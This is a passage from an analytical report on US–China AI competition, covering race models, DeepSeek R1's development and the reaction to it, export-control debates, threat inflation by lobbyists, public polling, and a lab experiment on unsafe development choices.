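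If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Closing the gap then makes a disaster more likely, as in the earlier models. But if the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close to the leader's level, the laggard gambles on a technology it doesn't yet know how to use safely. Catching up then lowers the shared risk. While the laggard is behind, it may see the gamble as its only chance, but once it draws level it can hope to win later with a safer version.

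This matters to a government that wants to discourage a rival by displaying its capabilities. In the limiting case above, showing a larger lead can only make the race safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, showing a lead helps if it is large enough to make the rival give up, but showing a moderate lead to a bitter and capable rival may provoke it to gamble. The effect depends mainly on whether the rival expects time to help it. If safety improves with experience and the rival thinks it can stay in contention, it has a reason to wait.

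Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology safer can backfire when competitors have avoided it, because the improvement may persuade them to start using it. An owner that shows a rival how to use a technology more safely could therefore face more risk, or at least gain less than it expected.

The size of the gap may also affect whether a bargain is possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far apart the two sides are.

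All these models treat enmity and decisiveness as fixed, but a display can change both. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity may be high. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may bring such a large advantage that losing the race would be dangerous. A display can create or increase this fear of losing by showing how powerful the technology is. Suppose a display reveals a gap of 0.6. If enmity is also 0.6, the leader can maintain complete safety in the limiting case. If the same display raises enmity to 0.9, the risk of disaster is one in three. A display that proves the leader is well ahead may therefore still make the race more dangerous, because it also shows the rival how much it could lose.

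The effect on decisiveness is probably similar. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states think a race is decisive when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the main technical facts, and a working example can lead them to do both. The researchers also expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. If AI companies can improve their models mainly by scaling up known methods, a small lead in resources should matter a lot, and the news that a rival is close should be especially alarming. If progress depends more on new ideas, the same news should matter less, because a company that is behind could still get lucky.

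## Did DeepSeek's R1 speed up the AI race?

The Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors and officials when it released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, but it is hard to show that R1 made the United States go much faster. Most of the large American steps that commentators called responses were already under way, and the big technology companies' spending grew at much the same rate before and after the release. R1 had a clearer effect on the debate over chip exports, and it probably encouraged Chinese companies to invest more. R1 was also itself a response to the American company OpenAI, which had shown four months earlier that reasoning models worked.

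### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

China had its own AI "Sputnik moment" years before R1. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, and the Chinese government stopped Chinese media from covering the match. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

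Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, calculates that China's goal for 2020 would have required its core AI industry to grow tenfold in three years. China was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year.

The evidence that AlphaGo prompted the plan comes mainly from two professors who had advised the government on AI. They told the New York Times, which did not name them, that the Go defeats had played a part, and both Ding and Quartz rely on that report. Other evidence also suggests a link. Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after AlphaGo beat Lee, and in April 2016 Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. A Beijing investor, writing for the Asia Society, recalls the victories as both a challenge and an inspiration.

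But Chinese planning for AI began before the Ke Jie match, and some of it before the Lee match. The government's "Internet Plus" programme dates from 2015, and the government soon tied its AI policy to it. In 2016 a five-year plan for new industries ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and in February 2017 the government added AI to its list of heavily funded "megaprojects". Ding also reports that the drafters of the 2017 plan seem to have known three American government reports on AI well, the first published in October 2016. If so, they learned from Washington's published plans as well as from DeepMind's program.

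Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, attribute China's AI plan mostly to domestic motives. They describe it as a product of central planning and "not a moonshot", aimed largely at Chinese problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. They add that the science ministry, which was losing influence, gave itself a leading role in the plan. AlphaGo probably made it easier to move AI to the top of an existing agenda.

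### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published results showing that o1's accuracy in mathematics improved with more training in this kind of reasoning and with more time to work on each problem. It hid the steps and kept the details of the method secret. Competitors therefore learned that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but not how to reproduce it.

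DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released R1 two months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. The researchers started from V3, a general model DeepSeek had released in December, and gave it problems with answers that a computer can check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

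Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and only correctness counts. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model can improve this way without any worked examples from people. During training, the first version's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, and its solutions grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work. Those solutions were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The researchers added some written examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8 percent on the same contest.

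DeepSeek revealed far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. It published the method and let anyone download the model, so competitors could test its claims and reuse its work. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from one popular site, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

How much o1 contributed to R1 is uncertain. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm behind R1 in early 2024, before o1 came out, so it was already heading that way. But CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* counts three other Chinese laboratories that announced models at the same time, shortly before the Lunar New Year at the end of January, and claimed they could match o1. The think tank suspects that the Chinese government orchestrated the releases, but it gives no evidence. Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the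 Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, describes DeepSeek as an outlier with no strong ties to the government. A simpler explanation is that all four had been working on the same idea since at least September and wanted to finish before the holiday.

### What the low price covered

Much of the alarm was about cost. The figure that circulated in January 2025, about $5.6 million, was the computing cost of training V3, which DeepSeek had published the previous December. The $294,000 figure for turning V3 into R1 came out only in September 2025, so it cannot have caused the panic.

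Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the price of the hardware. The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out the cost of training V3 and of trial runs on other chips with a smaller model. Goodrich says that outside estimates came closer to $100 million when they included engineering and other accumulated costs, and that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2021.

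DeepSeek had still become more efficient. Fist (2025), an analyst at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models from eight months earlier. He added that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry. By his figures, the trend would have cut costs by a factor of about 2.5 over those eight months, so V3 cost about a quarter of what the trend would predict.

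### The market fall of 27 January

R1 attracted little attention in the West for almost a week. Then DeepSeek's free chatbot topped the app store rankings, and on Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, Fortune, 2025) put the day's loss at more than $1 trillion across US stocks. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Prices partly recovered later that week.

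The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". President Donald Trump said it was a wake-up call for American industry, but also a good thing because companies would not have to spend as much.

Trump's second remark was close to what investors were thinking. They feared that American companies had spent too much, which is the opposite of the usual lesson of a Sputnik moment. Robert Trager, a co-author of several of the race models described earlier, told Meyer that people were selling because they thought a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains. If that is right, being first is worth less and there is less reason to race. Trager added that nobody yet knew whether it was right.

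### Why Washington was surprised

American officials had known about the Soviet rocket before the public did in 1957. Most officials in 2025 did not know about DeepSeek, although specialists did. Fist pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known. In the newsletter From the New World, the author recalls never hearing anyone in Washington mention the company in 2024.

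Fist argued that Washington's first reaction relied on DeepSeek's own account of what it had done because the government lacked people who could judge a foreign model for themselves. He compared this with 2023, when an advanced Chinese chip in a Huawei phone surprised American officials. Engineers with experience of the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government, whereas the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45. He proposed a dedicated team to predict what unreleased foreign models could do.

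His explanation fits the timing, since V3 and its price had been public for a month before the market fell. It also means the size of the alarm is a poor guide to how much difference R1 made. People who had followed DeepSeek through 2024 would have learned much less from the release.

### What came before R1 and what came after

The table lists the main steps that commentators have linked to R1. Several were too early for R1 to have caused them.

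| Date | Step | Relation to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which limits how many advanced American chips most countries can buy | Before R1 |
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's main order on AI safety | Same day, but he had promised it in his campaign |
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres | Planned earlier, with work in Texas already under way |
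| 23 January | Trump orders officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days | Before the market fall |
| 24 January | Meta says it will invest $60–65 billion in 2025 | Before the market fall |
| Late January | China announces a national AI investment fund, and the Bank of China promises up to $134 billion in loans | Probably prepared before R1 |
| 24 February | Alibaba promises at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud computing and AI | After R1 |
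| 15 April | Nvidia discloses that it now needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | After R1 |
| 13 May | The Trump administration drops the diffusion rule | After R1 |
| Mid-July | Washington tells Nvidia that it will allow H20 sales again | After R1 |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Ordered before the market fall |
| August | China's State Council issues its "AI Plus" policy for using AI across the economy | The premier had announced it in March 2024 |
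| December | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 chip | After R1 |

Even talk of a crash programme predates R1. A commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI the top recommendation of its 2024 report, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Company plans changed little at first. Goodrich noted in February that Microsoft and Meta were keeping their spending plans. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic argued that computing power still mattered, but they had a commercial interest in that view because they sell chips or depend on big models. Alphabet and Amazon announced larger budgets in early February, but they had also raised spending sharply the year before.

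The best evidence of haste comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said on the day of the market fall that his company would bring some releases forward. There is little sign of this in OpenAI's release dates. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, about when it had promised in December, and did not release the full o3 until April. R1 seems to have had more influence on OpenAI's policy towards open models. Altman conceded a few days later that the company might have been on the wrong side of history on open models, and in August 2025 it released its first freely downloadable language models in more than five years.

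The AI Action Plan also urged the government to support American open models because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide, and it told officials to evaluate Chinese models. R1 had made both subjects urgent. But Trump ordered the plan before most of Washington had heard of R1, and the plan's long passages on data centres, electricity and deregulation followed priorities he had already announced.

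### Chips, tightened and then loosened

According to Goodrich, Beijing hoped the story of R1 would deter Washington from further export controls by suggesting that they did not work. If so, this failed at first, as lawmakers from both parties called for limits on the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could still buy without a licence. The H20 was good at running finished models, which DeepSeek had to do to serve its new users. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20. The day after Nvidia disclosed this, leaders of the House committee on China wrote to the company about DeepSeek's possible use of its chips. The committee also published a report on DeepSeek that recommended stronger controls and closer monitoring of Chinese progress (summarised by the law firm Mintz, 2025).

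R1 was probably one cause of the April decision to restrict the H20. But the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers, and officials had reportedly discussed restricting the H20 before Trump took office.

The July reversal is harder to connect with R1. Officials presented it as part of a trade bargain in which China would resume exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories needed. Some also argued that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips. R1 strengthened that argument by suggesting that China would make progress despite export controls, but Huawei's improving chips supported it just as well. R1 therefore supported both sides of the export debate, and the trade war also helped the side that prevailed in July.

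In China, R1 may have mattered most for showing officials and investors that a small Chinese team could come close to the American leaders. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, met Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release, and on 17 February he attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs. Alibaba announced its investment a week later. The timing suggests R1 may have influenced Alibaba, but the company had also seen Stargate, and demand for its cloud services was growing, so R1 was at most one of several reasons.

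### Turning point or overreaction?

People who disagreed about R1 often meant different things by a turning point. Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, told the same House hearing as Fist that China had caught up, and that he was as stunned as the committee. RUSI reserves the phrase "Sputnik moment" for China overtaking the United States, which R1 did not do. It suggests that China could still do so if its companies put cheap models to better use across the economy, or if a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, succeeds.

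CSIS concluded that R1 was "not a Sputnik moment, yet", partly because DeepSeek depended on American hardware. Fist made the same point and added that the Soviet Union, unlike DeepSeek, had kept its technology closed. Because DeepSeek released R1 openly, an American company could apply its efficient methods with many more chips, so the release helped its American rivals as well as alarming them.

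The dispute with the most practical consequences was over whether export controls had failed. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) gathers the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. One fellow, Rush Doshi, divided commentators into "downplayers", who thought DeepSeek had secretly used more advanced chips, and "hypers", who thought it had got round the controls by ingenuity or smuggling. Doshi thought it too early to weaken the controls. His colleague Kat Duffy worried that they pushed China towards cheap, efficient AI that would appeal to most other countries.

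R1 is poor evidence that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek's founder named the shortage of advanced chips as the company's main problem.

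In Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the United States responded far worse to R1 than to Sputnik and appears to be giving up. After 1957 the government spent heavily on science and education. After R1, Trump proposed cutting the budget of the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent and that of the National Science Foundation by 56 percent, while raising tariffs and making foreign scientists less welcome.

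The contrast in federal policy is real, but R1 did not cause the proposed cuts. They came from the administration's hostility to universities and its wish to shrink the government, and they show that R1 did not change the administration's mind about public science. Tabarrok also concedes that the big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research, more than the whole federal government. Only the government could pay for a space programme in 1957, but private companies were already paying for the AI race in 2025, so a government could cut its science budget while the race went on.

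### What has happened since

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reported combined capital spending, including data centres, of roughly $150 billion in 2023 and roughly $250 billion in 2024. Tom's Hardware (2026) put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion and their plans for 2026, as of that spring, at about $725 billion. Spending therefore grew by about two-thirds in 2024, the year before R1, and by about two-thirds again in 2025, the year of its release. The plans for 2026 would increase it by about another three-quarters.

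These totals rule out the retreat investors feared in January 2025 and show no sudden acceleration that would need R1 as an explanation. R1 may still have mattered if spending would otherwise have slowed. But the companies' sales of AI services were growing fast and they were competing hard with one another, which would have been reason enough to keep building.

The Chinese lag has also changed less than the reaction to R1 suggested. In early 2025 Goodrich thought the American lead had shrunk from a supposed two years to between three and six months, and possibly to nothing. Fist estimated it at about eight months, based on V3. In testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. That average suggests the United States did not have a two-year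 lead even before R1, though it cannot show whether the gap narrowed afterwards.

Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open models, but these still trail the best closed ones. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. The difference in scores does not show precisely how many months behind the open models are.

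Chips may explain part of the remaining gap. Feith (2026), who favours strict export controls, told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, DeepSeek's efficiency made up for only some of China's shortage of computing power.

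## Who gains at home from a rival's demonstration?

A foreign display gives people at home a new argument for things they already wanted. Armed services can use it to ask for money, companies for contracts or looser rules, scientists for grants, and opposition parties to accuse the government of falling behind. The same people often explain to everyone else what the display means, so they have a reason and an opportunity to make the rival look stronger than it is. In AI, American companies have used competition with China to argue for and against export controls, for military contracts, and against safety rules. Officials seem to find the argument persuasive, but most voters want rules for AI anyway. Some who make the argument believe it, and it is partly true.

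### How threat inflation works

Threat inflation means making a danger look larger or nearer than the evidence justifies. It works best when the speaker knows things the audience doesn't, gains if the audience is alarmed, and expects nobody to check. In 1957 amateurs could pick up Sputnik's signal on their own radios, but only a few intelligence agencies could look for Soviet missile sites. During the missile gap, the highest estimates of the Soviet force came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles.

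A legislator can allow for a witness's interests if she knows them. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a dangerous gap, and an expert testifies that there is one. If he would always say so when a gap existed, and half the time when it didn't, she should raise her estimate to 46 percent. If he would say so regardless of the facts, she should stay at 30 percent. If she believes he is neutral and never wrong, she will raise it to 100 percent. Part of the inflation comes from an audience that overlooks the speaker's stake.

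People who gain at home from a rival's demonstration need not be lying about the threat. The admirals who demanded eight battleships in 1909 believed their figures. An official may lose his job for missing a real threat, but if he warns of one that never appears, he can say that the warning prevented it.

A rival's demonstration helps domestic groups make their case because it gives them a fact that everybody accepts. According to CleanTechnica's *How To Turn Science Into A Winning Issue* (2018), Democrats in Congress used Sputnik to score political points and to press for more money for research, education and space. But not every group that invokes a demonstration gains from it. Scientists did well after Sputnik but not after DeepSeek's R1. Invoking a demonstration seems to work mainly for groups that the government already favours.

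Exaggerating a rival's threat can reduce safety as well as raise spending. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a hostile rival takes less care when its lead is narrow. If lobbyists convinced a leader with a wide lead that the lead was narrow, it would also take less care, even though the rival had not changed.

### What American companies have asked for

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu summarises the main research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She draws on her forthcoming paper with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, and Coleman Snell. They date American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. Within a year, companies were using those fears to argue against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook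 users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put Americans behind Chinese competitors.

Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, also pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. Some of the budget growth would probably have happened without the lobbying, since AI was improving quickly and the armed forces had their own reasons to want it.

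In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he said he objected mainly because it covered only the largest models. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

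Companies have also disagreed about what the rivalry means for trade. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Many supporters of the controls believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would gain a lasting advantage. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, called them misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. At a conference in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American AI technology abroad. In the political economy magazine Phenomenal World (2025), one writer attributes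 the shift towards exports to profit, arguing that the controls had done all they could for American companies, which then looked overseas.

Each company's position on chip exports fits what it sells. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, while Nvidia and AMD want Chinese customers. The companies seem to be choosing arguments that suit their interests, but there is also a real disagreement about the technology. Withholding chips makes most sense if AGI is close, and several of Trump's advisers doubt that it is.

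Liu and her co-authors show what companies said and what they received, but it is harder to show that those statements produced the results. Much of the evidence for that comes from people who work in Washington. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, though he may be overstating his influence. Intelligence officials, who had some means of checking such claims, were harder to persuade. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told them China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

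The argument has also failed in Congress. Republican leaders twice tried and failed to add a ban on state AI regulation to must-pass bills (Toscano and Stone 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Trump then directed officials by executive order to draft a light national framework instead.

Liu and her co-authors have a position of their own, since they want more regulation and more cooperation with China. But Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research groups that she thinks shaped Biden's export policy. Her willingness to criticise those groups makes that part of her account more credible.

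### DeepSeek in the House

At a House subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek in April 2025, Thierer used the Chinese model to argue for a domestic programme. He said his worst fears had come true, listed the models that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had released within two months of R1, and argued that China understood AI as a source of economic, military and cultural power. His eight recommendations included support for open-source AI, more energy, skilled immigration, "balanced" copyright and privacy rules, and a federal law to override or suspend almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals. He concluded that Congress must not let fear-based policies hold AI back, "or else China wins".

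R1 supports some of these recommendations better than others. DeepSeek's open model spread quickly around the world, and that is a fair argument for American open models. But the state proposals were pending, so they could not explain how a Chinese company had caught up. DeepSeek also works under tighter political control than any American company, and Thierer stresses that R1 censors its answers to satisfy the Communist Party. If a company can come close to the leaders under those conditions, the amount of regulation may not determine who leads. Thierer could reply that censorship slows engineers less than dozens of conflicting safety laws would.

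At another House hearing six weeks later, Thierer opposed the same wave of state bills without relying on R1, arguing that they were an attempt to imitate Europe. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, likewise used R1 to defend an earlier decision, saying it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's AI order.

Thierer did not simply repeat what the largest companies wanted. He opposed industrial policy, which would have paid some of them, and export controls, which some of them supported. The other witnesses drew different lessons from the same model. Fist asked for federal action on research, energy and talent. According to TechTarget, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs an AI centre at New York University, asked for more support for the National Science Foundation and for shared computing resources for researchers. Much of this advice may have been good, but most of it was predictable from who was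 testifying.

### When the warning is partly right

A group that gains from a warning may still be right. Britain's admirals overestimated German shipbuilding in 1909, but they were right that Germany was building against Britain. The experts at the DeepSeek hearing warned against dismissing Chinese progress as imitation and said that Chinese companies were making genuine breakthroughs, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). There is also a serious case for protecting a technical lead. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued that the chip controls work, and cited complaints about them from DeepSeek's own founder.

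The claim that China is racing for AGI in particular is much more doubtful. Liu notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI Plus initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not made a concerted effort to pool computing power, which a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised around $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered.

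A programme's absence from published plans is weak evidence that it does not exist, however, since a government would not publish a secret one. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say that they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring ways to develop general AI. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews the arguments for and against the Cold War comparison and finds many ways to challenge it. The evidence best supports the claim that Chinese companies follow closely behind the American leaders with far less computing power. American lobbyists often cite this as if it proved that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence.

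People who sincerely believe in a race can also profit from it. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that urged the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. His investments suggest that he believes his forecast, and he will profit if others act on it.

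### Do voters respond to race language?

Voters have little idea who is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12 percent named the United States, and 33 percent were not sure. Chatbot users were as likely as non-users to name China. The London consultancy Public First found that clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries thought China was ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

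Many Americans already thought highly of Chinese AI research before R1. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, found that 52 percent of Americans who rated Chinese AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent who said the same of American research.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans surveyed rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership, so RAND attributes the worry to views of China rather than of the technology. The question about U.S. leadership did not mention any trade-off. In April 2026, the pollster Swartz asked 2,702 registered voters to choose, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead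 (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

Other polls found similar results, although groups with a stake in the issue paid for some of them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey commissioned by a coalition of artists who fear that AI will replace them. Toscano and Stone, whose Institute for Family Studies opposes a ban on state laws, showed voters an unattributed statement by David Sacks about cutting red tape to help American companies win. Of those voters, 35 percent agreed and 21 percent disagreed, whereas 60 percent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV asking AI developers to cultivate moral discernment. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* warns fellow conservatives that removing state protections in the name of beating China is not a winning message.

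GovAI tested whether race language changes people's minds, which polls cannot show, by randomly assigning people to read different messages. Some read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. The message about staying ahead changed opinions very little. Musk's warning lowered agreement with more military spending on AI by a reported 27 percent. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not show how any of the messages compares with no talk of a race.

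A survey experiment on schools had a similar result. *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education* reports that asking Americans about international competitiveness made them think less of their local schools but no more interested in spending money on them. Opinion on AI can change, though. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that good news about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Talk of a race with China seems to have little influence on voters. It may have more influence on officials, who hear it from lobbyists in person and expect to be blamed if the country falls behind.

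### The same story in China

Chinese officials gain from the rivalry too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that stories of a national mission, such as the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation, help justify central control over AI policy. American chip restrictions also strengthen the case for buying from Chinese suppliers. In 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspicions about its chips, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) expected bans on government purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency, which would clearly benefit Chinese chipmakers.

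*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the lead in core AI technologies, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes party leaders who present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival and then trim rules that might slow deployment. The evidence on their motives is circumstantial, because they debate policy in private. The Chinese public isn't asking for looser rules. In a survey of seven countries, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

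American talk of a race hurts people in China who want AI safety rules. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for those arguing for safeguards in China. Americans also use Chinese claims of success in their policy arguments. When DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT in the American app store, Chinese media called it a historic moment and quoted experts who said that China had caught up. Thierer cited these claims in an essay for the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment* as evidence that the United States had to change its policies.

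## What do experiments and statistical studies show?

Experiments suggest that people match a rival's risk-taking and that harm makes them more willing to fight, but hardly any test what happens when one side merely shows what it can do. Statistical studies of military exercises disagree about whether these displays provoke. Governments stage many displays because relations are already bad, so it is hard to separate the effect of the display from that of the quarrel. Most researchers also count only crises and wars, so their results miss a rival who quietly builds more weapons.

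### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units and the opponent 0.6, while two Unsafe players earned 2 each and two Safe players 1 each. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

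Unsafe development put only the winner at risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60 percent version had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

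Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to affect their choices. Both predictions failed, as players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions, whatever gamble they had picked.

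Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing that behaviour did not fit their model. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That rate could reflect the level of risk or the players' nationalities, since about 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits, the differences between versions in how often players chose Unsafe are not statistically significant.

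The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize unless a setback occurred, a risk of only 10 percent even in the 90 percent version, and could expect about 99 units.

### What the players responded to

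Once they could no longer rely on their registered predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.61, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If a player had just chosen Safe and otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe move by the opponent.

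In the registered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Differences between pairs therefore probably explain part of the larger figure.

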